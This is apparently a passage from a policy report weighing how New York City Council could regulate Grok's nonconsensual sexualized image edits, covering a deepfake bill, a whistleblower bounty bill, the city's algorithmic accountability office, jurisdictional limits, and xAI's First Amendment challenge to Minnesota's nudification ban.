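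Intro. 504 could also restrict legitimate speech. People have long mocked politicians with altered pictures, and a ban on every unauthorized depiction could cover an AI picture of the mayor asleep on the subway. Minnesota has a narrower law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, which a federal appeals court left in force in February. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. The ruling depended on that delay, so it gives the Council little reassurance. In 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. Williams's bill would be easier to defend if it covered only realistic fakes and clearly exempted satire.

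### Menin's whistleblower bill

Menin's bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. BKReader called it "Introduction 2605" and said she had introduced it the week before the follow-up hearing. That number is probably temporary, because the Council restarted its bill numbers in January 2026 and gives proposals a separate file number until they are formally introduced. Searching by Menin's name and the subject as well is therefore more reliable than searching by the number alone.

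The city already pays people for reporting violations. New Yorkers who film trucks idling illegally can receive 25% of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Such payments make sense when the evidence is inside a company and employees risk their careers by revealing it.

An engineer who proved that managers knew Grok was producing pictures like the teacher's and did nothing could still receive no money. The engineer would be due 25% of any penalty, but none of the five laws in the table would impose a fine for the pictures themselves. A fine for misleading consumers is possible, but the city would first have to bring and win that case. The Council also cannot promise a share of money that the state or the FTC recovers.

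Menin's bill would have done little for Devin Kim, because the thin safety staffing he alleges did not break a city law. New York's Labor Law already protects employees from retaliation when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety, but Kim sued in California under that state's law. For an engineer in New York, the bill would add a financial reward to the Labor Law's protection. It would be much more useful alongside a city law that imposes duties on AI companies.

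### The algorithmic accountability office

De La Rosa named oversight by the city's algorithmic accountability office as a way forward, Calibre800 reported. In late 2025 the Council passed Intro. 199, which creates the office. Alongside it, the Council passed Menin's Intro. 926, on standards, and Intro. 1024, which requires a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed before agencies use them. The Council says the office will "audit, monitor, and regulate agency AI tools" and investigate complaints from the public.

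Grok counts as an agency tool only if an agency uses it. If the teacher's school wanted Grok for lesson plans, the office might be able to examine it first, provided the law treats the school system as an agency. The office would have no obvious power over a stranger's use of Grok on X. The Council would have to pass another law to give it that power, and the office would need people who can test image models.

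The city could take the more modest step of refusing to buy AI from companies that fail its tests. Courts generally give governments more freedom in choosing what to buy than in regulating everyone. The office could publish its results for other cities to use. The influence on SpaceXAI would depend on how much it wants to sell to cities.

### How far a city can go

New York's constitution lets the city pass laws for the safety and well-being of its people if they don't conflict with state law. A city law can also fail if the state has reserved the whole subject for itself. This seems unlikely for intimate images, since the city and state laws have coexisted for years. A city rule on catastrophic AI risks would be more vulnerable, because SpaceXAI could argue that the state meant the RAISE Act to cover that subject completely.

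Federal law imposes further limits. Section 230 may protect a company from liability for what its users provide, though it is unclear whether that includes pictures Grok makes. The Constitution's commerce clause also restricts local laws that regulate business elsewhere. In 2025 a federal appeals court kept Minnesota from enforcing limits on generic drug prices because they applied to sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). The Council could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by limiting a Grok law to users in the city and pictures of city residents.

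Such a limit would be hard to apply because websites can usually tell which state a user is in, but are less reliable at telling the Bronx from Yonkers, the city just across its northern border. SpaceXAI might find it easier to change Grok across the whole state. That would please the Council, but the company could then argue that the city was regulating its neighbors.

The company's location in Texas should be less of an obstacle to a lawsuit by the city than it was to the subpoena. A New York court could probably hear a case over Grok's effects on New Yorkers. SpaceXAI's terms of service require users to sue in Texas, but the city would not be suing as a user. Collecting a large penalty might take longer, especially if the company appealed.

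### xAI's suit against Minnesota

The First Amendment is harder to plan for, and the best guide is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. Minnesota's legislature passed the ban 197 to 1 after three women testified. A man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. Minnesota was the first state to ban such tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Texas and California had also passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, while Florida and Utah had required platforms to remove images on request.

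Minnesota's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person or doing it for them. Nudifying means realistically showing an intimate part that the original picture did not show. The law exempts software that requires a user's technical skill, so it does not ban Photoshop. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the person shown can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

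Minnesota's law would probably cover the teacher's bikini picture. Its definition of intimate parts, borrowed from the state's sexual assault law, includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast and does not require them to be naked. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) accepts this reading. It contrasts a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo with a fully dressed person whom an AI tool puts in one, and says the law reaches only the second picture. The law would still not cover a picture that moved the teacher to the bed and left her coat on.

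#### What xAI argues

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, which would require the state to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive that test, known as strict scrutiny.

The company also says the law covers far too much. It applies even if the person shown consented or made the picture, and it has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, Fortune (2026) reported. The law does not exempt pictures with medical, artistic or political value. For example, Grok could not lawfully show a breast cancer patient how reconstruction could change her body.

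The strongest of these complaints is that the law imposes liability without fault. If users make 1,000 forbidden requests and the filters catch 950, the company could owe up to $25 million for the other 50, even if no competitor's filters could have caught them. A company facing that risk would probably block many lawful pictures as well. But Minnesota only has to prove that the tool made the picture, without spending years arguing over what managers knew.

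#### How Minnesota answers

Minnesota argues that it is regulating a tool, not speech. The state says xAI expresses nothing by offering an image editor, though Grok's users may express something by using it. It adds that xAI cannot argue on those users' behalf, because the company forbids them to make the images at issue and has sued at least one of them.

If a judge agreed that the law ignores content, Minnesota would only need to show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. But a judge has to look at what a picture shows to decide whether someone has nudified it, so the law seems to depend on content. Minnesota replies that the law is meant to prevent harm and treats nudified politicians and pop stars alike.

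Minnesota argues persuasively that existing laws are not enough, because laws on sharing and removal help only after someone has made the picture and the victim has found it. The state compares this to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. xAI's complaint listed more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, 50,000 suspended accounts and 244 arrests in 2026. The company offered these figures as evidence that it enforces its rules, while Minnesota uses them to show how much abuse continues despite existing laws.

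The state's answer on consent is less convincing. It says adults who want a nude picture can take one, but that does not help the cancer patient, who wants to see a body she does not yet have. On satire, the state says the ban applies only to pictures realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. That would protect a cartoonish picture of a shirtless senator, but perhaps not a photorealistic one that is funny because it looks real.

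#### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order against the law on 31 July and a longer one on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, calling the constitutional issues "complex" and leaving them for later in the case, MPR News (2026) reported.

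xAI appealed. On 9 September Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The company then went to the federal appeals court in St. Louis, which put the law on hold on 2 October, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This was three days before the Council's first hearing.

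The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win, which is one factor in granting such an order, but the order does not settle the constitutional question. The court appears not to have ruled again in the appeal by early December.

The US Justice Department has also entered the case. In a filing on 18 August, it argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, though it took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). States often pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that alone does not make them invalid. But the filing suggests that a New York City law could face opposition from the federal government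 as well as from SpaceXAI.

Even so, the law had an effect before any court enforced it. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time of Frank's September ruling. xAI had also told the court that it could turn off image editing selectively. The company can therefore comply in one state without shutting down Grok everywhere, which makes it harder to argue that local rules are unworkable.

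### What the Council could take from Minnesota

A ruling from St. Louis would not bind judges in New York. They would have to follow *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a decision of the federal appeals court in Manhattan that Minnesota cites. The case concerned software for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court held that code can be speech, but upheld an order against distributing the software because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. New York City could make the same argument about Grok's image editor, though SpaceXAI would answer that breaking copy protection does not produce a new picture.

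The Council could also avoid some of Minnesota's problems by making a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, and by exempting pictures made with the subject's consent. Each change would make the law easier to defend but harder to enforce. The city would have to prove what precautions were reasonable, and a company that cannot check consent would either block every such edit or rely on users' word, which may be false.

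Sexualized pictures without nudity are the hardest to regulate. New York could adopt Minnesota's longer list of body parts, which would cover the bikini. A ban on "suggestive" pictures would also protect the teacher if Grok made her picture suggestive but left her coat on. However, it would be so vague that companies might block ordinary fashion photographs, and a court could well strike it down. Banning realistic edits that expose a listed body part or show a sexual act might be a good compromise. The city could then use consumer protection law to hold companies to any broader promises they make.

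### The Council's steps since 16 October

At the end of the follow-up hearing, De La Rosa said the Council would keep pursuing legislation. A week later she told The Riverdale Press that the committee had "letters prepared for follow-up". The committee does not appear to have published the letters or any reply from SpaceXAI. As far as the public record shows, it has announced no further hearing with the company, and there has been no vote on Intro. 504 or Menin's whistleblower bill.

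Each bill needs 26 votes in the full Council to pass. Mayor Mamdani would then have 30 days to sign or veto it, and it would become law if he did neither. The Council could override a veto with 34 votes. Members can still amend both bills, so Williams could extend Intro. 504 beyond elected officials, and Menin could add a rule for AI companies to the bill that rewards people for reporting violations.
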